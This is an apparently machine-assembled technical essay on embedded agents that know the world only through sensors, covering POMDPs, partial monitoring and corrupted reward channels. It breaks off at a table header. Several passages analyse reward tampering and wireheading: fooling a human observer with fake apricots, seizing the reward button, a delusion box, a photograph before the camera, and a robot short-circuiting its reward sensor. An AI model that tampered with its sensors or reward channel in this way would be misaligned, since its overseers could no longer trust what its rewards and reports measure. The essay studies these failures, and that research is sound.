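# Embedded agents that know the world only through their sensors: what they can aim at, predict and control

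## Agents, sensors and three places to put a goal

In the theory of artificial intelligence and rational choice, an agent is anything that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings, such as a thermostat or a person. Neither receives the state of its surroundings directly. A thermostat responds to a signal from a metal strip, so holding a match near the strip turns off the heating even in a cold room. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and what they can do, treats this gap between the surroundings and the signal as a problem about goals. People usually want an agent to bring something about in the world, but the rule that picks its actions can use only the sensor readings.

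Which goals about the world can an agent pursue when it receives only sensor readings, and what must its designer build in beforehand to make that possible? What does an agent end up doing if it chooses its actions using something it can compute from those readings, such as how well it predicts them or how much it controls them, especially when it can also act on the sensors?

### The loop

At each step the agent acts, the environment's state changes, and the sensors deliver a reading that depends on the new state. The standard formal version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adopted it from operations research for use in artificial intelligence. The paper's motivating example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot may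 be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but not know whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

Write $x$ for the environment state, $a$ for an action and $o$ for a percept, meaning everything the sensors deliver at one step, including a reward signal if there is one. Three rules then fix the whole process:

$$T(x' \mid x, a), \qquad Z(o \mid x', a), \qquad \pi(a \mid h).$$

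The transition rule $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $x$ into state $x'$. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than $x$ and $a$ matters to that probability. The sensor rule $Z$ gives the probability of percept $o$ once the environment has reached $x'$. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's side of the loop, and it gives the probability of each action after a history

$$h_t = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_t, o_t),$$

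the sequence of everything the agent has done and received so far. The state $x$ does not occur in the policy at all. If two situations have produced the same history, the agent acts the same way in both (or with the same odds), however much they differ behind the sensors. That simple fact is why some goals about the environment are provably out of reach.

The environment state can even drop out of the description. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define a possible world $Q$ by nothing more than the probabilities $p_Q(h)$ of the percepts in $h$ when someone imposes the actions in $h$. The probability that policy $\pi$ produces the history $h_t$ in world $Q$ is then

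$$p_Q(h_t)\,\prod_{r=1}^{t} \pi(a_r \mid h_{r-1}).$$

The first factor depends on the world and the second on the agent. Nothing about the world can affect what the agent receives, whatever the agent does, unless it changes $p_Q$.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) draws the boundary between agent and environment inside a robot's body. An action is the signal sent to the motors, and a sensor value is the signal that comes back, so a slipping wheel or a noisy lens belongs to the environment. The paper also uses separate probabilities for how the physical system really behaves ($p$) and for the agent's model of it ($q$), because the agent generally has no access to the true dynamics.

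### Belief, and one update

Histories get long. A POMDP agent can replace its history with a belief, which is a probability $b(x)$ for each possible environment state. After taking action $a$ and receiving percept $o$, it computes the new belief $b'$ from the old one by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(x') = \frac{Z(o \mid x', a)\,\sum_x T(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor $Z$ then reweights each state by how likely the percept is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one again.

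Kaelbling and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. Four squares lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The agent can tell whether it is on the goal square, but the other three squares look identical. It can move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the agent runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of one third to being on each of the other three squares.

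The agent moves east. Before it looks, its belief over the four squares is 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the right-hand end.

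The agent's two percepts were identical, each showing a blank square. Its belief changed because it combined them with a rule about how moves work, which it had before it took a step. If the rule is right, Kaelbling and colleagues note, the history contains no information about the current state that the belief lacks. With a wrong rule, the same calculation produces a confident belief about the wrong square.

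### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky supplies an example that makes the trouble with goals easy to see, in Arbital's *Environmental goals* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment). Someone wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video image of the room and a reward signal, which a human observer sends by pressing a button on seeing an apricot there. The variables are these:

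- $E_{1,t}, \ldots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$, and $E_{1,t}$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate.
- $S_t$ is the camera image, a complicated function of the environment.
- $R_t$ is the reward channel, which depends on the environment and on the agent's action.
- $A_t$ is the action, which together with the present environment determines the next one.

In the loop's notation, the state $x_t$ is the whole list of $E$'s and the percept $o_t$ is the pair $(S_t, R_t)$. The goal is $E_1$, which the agent never receives.

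This does no harm as long as the observer presses the button exactly when there is an apricot, because the agent can then get the reward only by delivering the fruit. Arbital lists four ways the agent could get the reward without delivering an apricot. It can fool the observer with easily made fake apricots, take control of the button, change how a button press becomes a percept, or take over the reward channel outright. The last three bypass the observer's judgement.

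Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem, which he presents as untested. During a training phase, the designer clips the agent's actions to a narrow range, such as outputs between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, only the first $m$ environment variables ever change. The rest stay at zero, and as long as they do, $R_t = E_{1,t}$. Later the range widens, and some non-zero settings of the remaining variables yield reward more easily, with no apricot on the plate. One would expect an agent trained by current methods to produce apricots at first and then switch to those settings. The training phase could not distinguish the goal "get the reward" from the goal "deliver the apricot", because reward and delivery always coincided during it.

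The camera does not settle the matter either, because an agent with enough control over its surroundings can put a screen in front of it. An experimenter could build a simulation in which some part of the image always matches $E_1$, but an agent that seemed to pass the test there might only have learned to aim at that part of the image.

### Where the goal can go

The most direct score the designer can give the agent to maximise is a percept objective, a function $u(o_1, \ldots, o_T)$ of the percepts alone. In the example, that might be the sum of the rewards $R_t$, or the number of frames that show something apricot-coloured. The agent can evaluate this score exactly because it has a record of every percept. All four failures on Yudkowsky's list count as successes by this score, as does using a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach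 it.

A designer who finds this unsatisfactory can set the goal on the agent's model instead. A model-based objective scores the states that the model contains, weighted by belief:

$$\sum_x b_T(x)\, u(x).$$

For the apricot, this is the probability the agent assigns to there being an apricot on the plate. The agent can evaluate this too. Kaelbling and colleagues use an expression of this form for reward and admit that it looks odd, since the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They argue that the agent's belief comes from a correct model of the transitions and the sensors, so the average over beliefs equals the true expected reward. The defence works, but only if the model is correct. Suppose the agent's model allows for a real apricot or an empty plate, at even odds, and for a camera that is right 95 times in 100. One picture of an apricot raises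 the agent's belief that an apricot is there to 0.95. A wax apricot gives the same picture and the same 0.95, because the model has no state for wax.

The model may also have no variable that the goal could refer to. Biehl and colleagues point out that the modelled percepts and actions have to match the real ones, or the agent could not feed its data in, but the designer can choose any environment states for the model. For example, each state could be the complete record of past percepts and actions. Such a model can predict percepts well without any variable that stands for an apricot.

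The person in the example actually wanted an environmental objective, a function $u(x_0, \ldots, x_T)$ of the environment states themselves. Russell and Subramanian define an agent's performance this way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A "perceptual filter" turns each state into a percept, the agent is a function from percept histories to actions, and the utility is a function of the history of states. They describe the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't have to represent it. One of their illustrations is a machine that scans addresses on letters and routes each letter to a bin. The machine chooses the bin using the scan, but its utility depends on what ends up in the bins.

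Evaluating an environmental objective requires independent access to the state, meaning access by some route other than the agent's percepts. For the apricot, that could be a person who walks over and bites it. Independence comes in degrees. The observer with the button was supposed to be the independent check, but a good enough fake will fool the observer's eyes.

An agent can still serve an environmental objective, as the thermostat usually does. But the quantity an agent computes when it chooses is always percept-based or model-based, so we need to work out when raising that quantity also raises the environmental one.

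### Goals with nobody at the button

Some agents have no reward button. A self-directed information strategy is a rule for choosing actions to raise or lower a quantity computed from the agent's own percepts, actions and beliefs, with no outside reward. Machine learning researchers usually call this "intrinsic motivation". Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, takes "intrinsic" to mean that the reward depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and uses no hidden properties of the environment. Biehl and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a function that takes the agent's current model and a sequence of actions it is considering, and returns a number. A count of how often each percept has occurred fits Belikov's wording easily, but it fits the stricter version only if the agent's beliefs already include the count. Biehl and colleagues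 leave open whether their version would work as a general definition.

The quantity varies. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts such objectives by whether they score the agent's predictions, the spread of states it has visited, or the link between its choices and their outcomes. The direction also varies, as one rule may reward percepts that are hard to predict and another may penalize them. In every case the agent can compute the score itself, without anyone having to judge whether there is an apricot, so a self-directed strategy is always a percept objective or a model-based one. Because the strategy doesn't refer to apricots, any good it does in the world has to come from some connection between the agent's information and the world's condition.

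### Alexei and Emmy

The loop assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Her choice of action is also a fact about the environment.

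Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, meaning that they are outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment it acts on.

The idealised dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical definition of a universally capable learner. It assumes that some computer program $q$ generates its percepts, and it does not know which. It considers all programs, gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so that short programs count for most, and discards each program that contradicts the history. Then it looks ahead to the last step $m$ of its life and picks the action with the highest predicted total reward:

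$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions, $r$ is the reward part of a percept and $o$ is the rest of it. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI plans for each percept it might receive and assumes that it will keep choosing well. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, and as "only limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep improving its guess at the answer, but there is no point at which the guess is known to be final. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds that Bayesian agents of this kind typically do well only if the true environment is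 among their hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable environment, but a world that contains AIXI is not among them because AIXI is not computable. The bracket in the formula contains only rewards, so AIXI is a pure case of a percept objective. Given the apricot task, it would maximise the sum of the $R_t$.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They warn against treating these as four separate problems. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is unclear which inputs and outputs are the agent's own.

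The apricot example falls somewhere between Alexei's situation and Emmy's. It uses Alexei's notation, in which the agent receives a percept and sends out an action. But the button and the screen in front of the camera are objects in the room, and the example represents them as environment variables, like the apricot. Dualistic models can represent a good deal of an agent's embedding this way, by moving more and more of the sensor into the environment. They still leave the agent's memory and the computation that picks its actions outside the environment, while Emmy's are in the room too.

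## When an unobserved goal can be pursued and when it cannot

Even Alexei, who plays the game from outside, could care about facts in it that he can never check. His case is the simplest one for finding when such goals can be pursued, because nothing in it depends on sensors that the agent can tamper with.

### Two worlds with the same histories

In a simplified version of the apricot task, the agent receives a picture of a fruit on a plate and must accept or reject the fruit. It should accept real apricots and reject wax ones, but the two look identical in the pictures.

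The argument against pursuing an unobserved goal starts from the fact that an agent's actions depend only on its history. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* describes the world as a black box for the brain.

The argument also needs two different worlds $Q$ and $Q'$ that are observationally equivalent:

$$p_Q(h) = p_{Q'}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

Because $p_Q(h)$ takes the actions as given, the equation covers every way of acting, including every experiment the agent could run and doesn't.

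Finally, the two worlds must differ in how they score on the goal. Accepting the fruit scores 1 if it is real and 0 if it is wax.

Now let $f(h)$ be any number the agent computes from its history $h$. After a history in which it accepted the fruit, $f(h)$ has the same value in both worlds, but the environmental objective is 1 in $Q$ and 0 in $Q'$, so $f(h)$ cannot match it in both. Any policy also produces each history with the same probability in $Q$ and $Q'$, so it accepts the fruit with the same probability $\alpha$ in both. Its verdict is correct with probability $\alpha$ when the fruit is real and $1-\alpha$ when it is wax. These probabilities add up to one, so no policy can beat a coin toss in both worlds.

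The reasoning is valid, but it shows only that an agent cannot directly evaluate a goal about something its percepts leave open. The stronger conclusion, that the agent cannot pursue such a goal at all, would follow only if pursuing a goal meant fitting its behaviour to each of two worlds its percepts can't distinguish, and it usually doesn't.

### Acting well without being able to check

An agent can have a prior that favours one world. If it starts out 90 per cent sure that the fruit is real, it accepts, and if nine fruits in ten really are real, it is right nine times in ten. What it can't do is improve on that. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a history $h$ are

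$$\frac{b(Q \mid h)}{b(Q' \mid h)} = \frac{p_Q(h)}{p_{Q'}(h)} \cdot \frac{b(Q)}{b(Q')} = \frac{b(Q)}{b(Q')},$$

because the two likelihoods are equal and cancel. The odds stay at nine to one forever. All of the agent's success comes from whoever chose the prior, and if that person was wrong, no percept will ever correct the mistake.

An agent can sometimes use an experiment to distinguish worlds that look the same. Wax fruit looks like real fruit but feels different, so an agent that can squeeze the fruit can tell which it has, while an agent with only a camera cannot. This doesn't refute the argument, since worlds that a squeeze can distinguish were never observationally equivalent. But it does show that people are wrong to conclude, as they often do, that nothing could distinguish two worlds just because they look the same. Some worlds can't be distinguished by any available test. If the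 client wants an apricot that nobody stole, for example, squeezing it won't reveal whether it was stolen.

Sometimes the agent can achieve its goal without knowing which world it is in. Suppose a sealed crate in the room holds real apricots in both worlds, and the agent can swap the fruit on the plate for one from the crate without any downside. Swapping puts a real apricot on the plate in either world, even though the agent never learns what was there before.

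An agent may also attain a goal that nothing inside it evaluates, if someone else has done the evaluating. In *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, Langer and Ay (2021) simulate two-wheeled robots on a racetrack. A robot dies when its body touches a wall, and each of its two feelers registers only whether it is touching something. Langer and Ay set survival as the goal, calculate which rules for turning feeler signals into wheel speeds make it likely, and give the robots those rules. Evolution can produce a similar result without calculating anything, because organisms whose reactions kill them leave fewer descendants.

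This last case is probably the most serious problem for the strong reading, since most thermostats and animals are like it. But the designer got around the limit by knowing something about the track. The same rules would produce the same wheel speeds in any world with the same feeler signals, even one where those speeds were wrong.

### What a known model gives the agent

An agent with a correct model can replace a reward that depends on the hidden state with the average of that reward over its beliefs about the state, as Kaelbling and colleagues do. It is therefore not limited to following rules that someone else worked out.

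Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, study a case where the replacement is especially clean. In a passive POMDP, the agent's actions affect its costs but not the state of the world, as when someone bets on a horse race. Let $c(x,a)$ be the cost of action $a$ in state $x$. The expected cost of a policy at one step is

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,a)] = \sum_h \Pr(h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \sum_x b_h(x)\, c(x,a),$$

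where $b_h$ is the agent's belief after the history $h$. The formula can take this form because the policy looks only at the history, so once $h$ is fixed, the action has no further connection with the hidden state. The last sum contains nothing hidden. The agent can compute it for each action and choose the action with the smallest value, and no other policy based on histories has a lower expected cost at that step. Since a bet doesn't change the next race, doing this at every step solves the whole problem. In an ordinary POMDP the action also affects later states and percepts, so the agent has to plan ahead, but it can make the same replacement at each step of the plan.

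Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.95 that a fruit is real, and a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1. Accepting has an expected loss of 0.05 and rejecting 0.95, so the agent accepts. If its model is right, the agent will be wrong on about one such plate in twenty. The actual loss on each plate is either 0 or 1, and the agent may never find out which. The agent pursues a goal about the fruit only on the weak reading, in that it does as well as any agent with those percepts could but never evaluates the goal.

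The agent can still do this calculation when two worlds are equivalent, because its model can include both as states whose odds never change. But the answer is only as good as those odds, and it is a strong assumption that the model is correct.

### How much the signals have to reveal

An agent without reliable odds has to learn which action is better as it acts. The theory of partial monitoring gives an exact condition for when this is possible.

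*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game of $T$ rounds. In each round the agent picks an action while the world produces an outcome. One table gives the agent's loss for each pair of action and outcome, and another gives the signal it receives. The agent knows both tables from the start but never sees its loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

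For the fruit, with the uninformative picture left out, the tables are these:

| Action | Loss if real | Loss if wax | Signal if real | Signal if wax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Reject | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Squeeze | $c$ | $c$ | soft | hard |

Squeezing leads to the right verdict but bruises the fruit, at a cost of $c$ between 0 and 1.

To state the condition, write $\ell_i$ for the row of losses of action $i$. Write $S_k$ for the signal matrix of action $k$, with one row for each signal and one column for each outcome, and a 1 wherever that outcome produces that signal. If $p$ lists the probabilities of the outcomes, then $S_k p$ lists how often each signal appears when the agent takes action $k$. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of actions $i$ and $j$,

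$$\ell_i - \ell_j \in \bigoplus_k \operatorname{Im} S_k^{\top}.$$

The difference in loss between any two actions must be a weighted combination of the rows of the signal matrices. The agent can then estimate how much better one action is than the other by applying the same weights to the signal frequencies it observes, without needing to observe the loss or the outcome.

Suppose accepting and rejecting are the only actions. Both have the signal matrix $(1\;\;1)$, since the same blank signal follows either outcome, so their linear combinations are all multiples of $(1,1)$. The difference in loss, $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$, is not such a multiple, so the game is "hopeless", the technical term for a game whose regret grows in proportion to $T$. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) uses two actions with the same feedback as its example of a hopeless game. The linear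 growth can also be checked directly. An agent that accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the fruit has regret $\alpha T$ if every fruit is wax and $(1-\alpha)T$ if every fruit is real, so its regret is at least $T/2$ in one of the two cases.

Squeezing changes this because its signal matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose rows can be combined to give any pair of numbers, including $(-1,1)$. The agent gets its estimate by subtracting the frequency of soft fruit from the frequency of hard fruit.

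How fast the agent learns depends on $c$, the loss from squeezing. When half the fruit is real, accepting and rejecting each lose 1/2 on average. If $c$ is more than 1/2, squeezing is worse than either of them at that point, so the agent must incur extra loss to get information where it most needs it. The game is then globally but not locally observable, and regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. If $c$ is 1/2 or less, squeezing is among the best actions at that point, and regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

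The exponent 2/3 comes from a simple trade-off. If the agent squeezes $n$ fruits and then sticks with whichever verdict looks better, the squeezing adds regret proportional to $n$. The estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if the supply is close to half and half, the agent may settle on the worse verdict and lose about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on each remaining plate. The total regret, $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, is smallest when $n$ is around $T^{2/3}$. For a million plates, ignoring constants, regret is then around 10,000. Without squeezing, it would be at least 500,000 in the worse case.

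No scheme can improve on the exponent. Bartók and colleagues prove this by again comparing two worlds, in this case two supplies on either side of the tie, one with slightly more than half real fruit and the other with slightly less. Accepting and rejecting produce the same signals under both, so only the action with the higher loss can distinguish them. The proof sets the gap between the supplies at about $T^{-1/3}$, where the agent loses about as much by finding out which supply it has as by not finding out.

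Bartók and colleagues prove that these are the only possibilities for finite games. Apart from logarithmic factors, worst-case regret is either zero or grows as $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. For games against an adversary, their theorem excludes those with duplicate or "degenerate" actions, which *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) covers. Regret is zero when one action is best whatever the outcomes, as with the sealed crate, because the agent has nothing to learn. The thresholds also hold beyond finite games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) use the same conditions for games in which reward depends linearly on an unknown vector.

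The condition concerns differences in loss, so it is stricter in some ways and looser in others than one might guess. Bartók and colleagues give a game with six outcomes in which one action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 and the other loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The signals identify each of the first four outcomes but don't separate the fifth from the sixth. The second action is better in both of these, but the agent still needs to tell them apart, because the advantage is 3 in the fifth and 5 in the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs 45 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent is either always the fifth or always the sixth. If it is the fifth, the first action is better on average by 0.6, and if it is the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. The agent can never find out which it is, so the game is hopeless.

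In pricing, an agent can successfully pursue a goal defined on a quantity it never observes, without starting from a prior over that quantity. A seller names a price, and the buyer has a secret maximum. The seller learns only whether the sale went through, so it never sees the maximum or how much more it could have charged. But the difference in loss between two neighbouring prices depends only on how often each leads to a sale, which the seller can count. The game is globally observable, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

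However, low regret guarantees less than it seems to, because regret compares the agent only with the best single action. If 60 per cent of the fruit is real and squeezing carries a penalty of more than 1/2, the best single action is to accept everything. An agent with very low regret will then keep accepting wax fruit on four plates out of ten, and still can't tell it from real fruit.

The theorem also assumes that signals keep their meaning. The table lists wax as feeling hard, and nothing the agent does can change the table. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that can change what its own sensors report.

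### When the reward signal may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop the assumption that the agent knows what its signals mean. Their agent can see which state $s$ it is in, but the reward it observes may be false. Each state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$, and the agent observes

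$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In the shower, $C_s$ maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1.

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ instead of $\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function turns its input $r$ into $1-r$ before applying the original corruption. The two reversals cancel, so the observed rewards are the same and every policy behaves identically in both worlds. But a policy that collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world collects $t-G$ in the mirror world.

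The bound follows in a line. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the original. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror is then $t-m$. Adding the policy's regret in the two worlds gives

$$(M-G) + \big((t-m)-(t-G)\big) = M-m,$$

so its regret in one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. The total $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, and choosing the world where it is largest gives the theorem. For the robot, this means that it has no grounds for leaving the shower to bake cakes. Perhaps the shower reward is false, but perhaps the cake reward is.

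Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a signal that can be false in any way has no connection with the truth. For their next, more surprising result, they assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with the Bayesian agent that did so well with a known model. The Bayesian agent treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. In the worst world of a suitably chosen class, both agents lose nearly as much as possible. With ten risky states, meaning states the designers have not guaranteed to be free of corruption, the loss per step approaches 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

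Suppose the Bayesian agent visits every state and settles on a favourite. The class contains another world with exactly the same observed rewards, where that favourite is really the worst state and the state with the lowest observed reward is really the best. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. The result holds for nearly every prior, except very even ones that leave the agent with no favourite. But this is a worst-case result. The Bayesian agent by definition does as well as possible on average over its own prior, which may be good enough if the prior is good. Still, treating the reward as evidence doesn't protect an agent that can't find out which evidence is bad.

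The agent is stuck because it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other reading can contradict a falsely high one. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. This feedback might come from stories about the shower or from a person who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully.

The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be $(0,1)$ with neither state corrupt, $(0,0)$ with the second corrupt, or $(1,1)$ with the first corrupt. A decoupled agent reads the rewards of both states from each state, and gets $(0,1)$ both times. If the true rewards were different, both states would have to be corrupt, and at most one is,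 so the true rewards are $(0,1)$.

Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that is guaranteed safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, it can take a majority vote of the readings, because at most $q$ of them are false and the true ones agree. The Bayesian agent's average regret then goes to zero.

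The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is looking at. Everitt and colleagues think this assumption is natural for faulty sensors but less so for a supervisor with systematically mistaken opinions. Convincing wax fruit violates it, because the fruit deceives a camera from every corner of the room. A vote among cameras would then be unanimous and wrong. If every state could be corrupt in a consistent way, the original impossibility result holds again.

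### The distinctions an agent can make

In the cases so far, whether an agent can reach a goal has depended on which worlds its sensors and actions can distinguish. Ay and Löhr (2016) define that set of distinctions in its own right in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*. They take the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as it exists for a particular animal.

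Their definition uses two collections of events. An event is anything that may or may not be true of the world, such as "the fruit is wax", and each collection is a $\sigma$-algebra, so it also contains the negations and combinations of its members. The larger collection holds the events that an outside observer can distinguish. The smaller one is a subset of it that holds the events accessible to the agent, and is called the agent's Umwelt. With finitely many states, one can construct the Umwelt by treating two states as equivalent when every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of sensor readings from both. The Umwelt then consists of the events that have the same truth value in any two equivalent states.

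In Kaelbling and colleagues' example of four squares in a row, three squares look identical to the agent. But if it moves east, the chance that it next sees the goal is 0 from the first square, 0.9 from the second and 0.1 from the fourth. The three squares are therefore not equivalent, and the agent's position belongs to its Umwelt even though no single percept reveals it. Suppose some of the squares are also painted blue, but no sensor responds to colour and colour has no effect on movement. The event "the agent is on a blue square" is in the Umwelt only if the colours follow a fixed pattern that the agent's model includes. If the colours could be anything, no sequence of moves will reveal them.

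The argument about equivalent worlds does not apply to a goal whose score depends only on events in the Umwelt. Such a goal can still be hard to pursue, because two states count as different if their probabilities differ at all. The agent may need many trials to detect the difference, and it may get only one.

The same idea suggests a practical step, which is to describe the world's behaviour entirely in terms the agent has access to. Langer and Ay do this for their racetrack robots. In place of the rules for how the track and the robot's position produce the next reading, they use a single table: the probability of the next feeler signals given the present signals and the present wheel speeds. In the notation of the POMDP, they sum out the hidden states:

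$$\Pr(o' \mid o, a) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \Pr(x \mid o)\; T(x' \mid x, a)\; Z(o' \mid x', a).$$

They estimate the table from the robots' own sensor and motor data. For each feeler length, they store 20 million of these values from robots that start at random places and move arbitrarily.

The table depends on how the robot has been moving, because it uses $\Pr(x \mid o)$, the chance of being at each place given the present reading. A robot that steers well will meet the same reading in different places from one that wanders at random, so a table made from random movements may be wrong for it. The table also ignores everything before the present reading. For the four squares, with the agent equally likely to be on any of the three blank ones, it would give a one-in-three chance of seeing the goal after a move east from a blank square. The true chance is 0, 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the square, and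 an agent that remembered its last few moves could often work out which square it was on.

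## Goals about what the sensors report, and agents that can change the report

The racetrack robots can change what their feelers report only by driving somewhere else, but many agents have other ways to change their readings. A robot with an arm can reach its own camera, and a program can sometimes write to the file that holds its score. A percept objective gives full credit for readings produced in these ways.

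### A photograph in front of the lens

Suppose the designer of the apricot agent scores it by whether the final camera frame shows an apricot. The agent tries to put a real apricot on the plate and succeeds with probability 0.8. The camera reads the plate correctly with probability 0.95. The frame shows an apricot if the fruit is there and the camera is right, or if the plate is empty and the camera is wrong:

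$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77.$$

If the agent does nothing, the probability is 0.05. An agent that can only choose between these two options will get the fruit, so here the percept objective leads to what the designer wants.

If the agent also has a photograph of an apricot that fills the frame when held in front of the lens, it can make the frame show an apricot with probability 1. An agent that maximises its score will use the photograph, and the probability of an apricot on the plate will fall from 0.8 to 0.

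Improving the agent or the camera doesn't fix this. An agent that never drops the fruit still scores only 0.95 with the old camera, and the clumsy agent scores 0.8 with a perfect camera. Even a perfect agent with a perfect camera only ties with the photograph. A penalty of more than 0.23 for using the photograph would make the clumsy agent with the old camera deliver fruit again, but the designer would need some way to detect the photograph.

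An agent wireheads when it raises its measured score by acting on the measuring process instead of on what that process was meant to measure. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give general conditions under which wireheading is the best policy. Under the sensor rule $Z(o \mid x', a)$, an action can affect the percept directly or by changing the state $x'$. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the percept only through the state. They assume that some other action $a_w$ is available in every state and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while no task-focused action has an expected reward above some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.

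Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. An agent that always chooses $a_w$ collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can collect more. An agent that takes one task-focused action and then does as well as possible collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0,$$

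so the agent never prefers the task, however much or little it cares about the future. In the apricot example $r_{\text{task}}$ is 0.95, the chance of a good frame when the fruit is already on the plate.

The proof is short because it makes strong assumptions. Manipulating the sensors must have no downside, be certain to succeed, and remain possible forever. An agent that isn't sure it can manipulate its sensors has to weigh trying to do so against doing the intended task.

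### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study that choice for four kinds of agent. They split the environment into an inner environment, where everything of interest happens, and a delusion box between it and the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts. One part, $a^e_t$, goes to the inner environment as usual. The other, $d_t$, is a program for the box, which turns the inner environment's output $o^e_t$ into the percept the agent receives:

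$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The program initially copies its input unchanged. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe that a box probably exists.

All four agents are variants of AIXI that maximise expected future utility under a prior $\rho$ over programs. Here $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history $h$. The agents differ in how they define utility and in which future steps they count.

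| Agent | Utility after history $h$ | Future steps that count |
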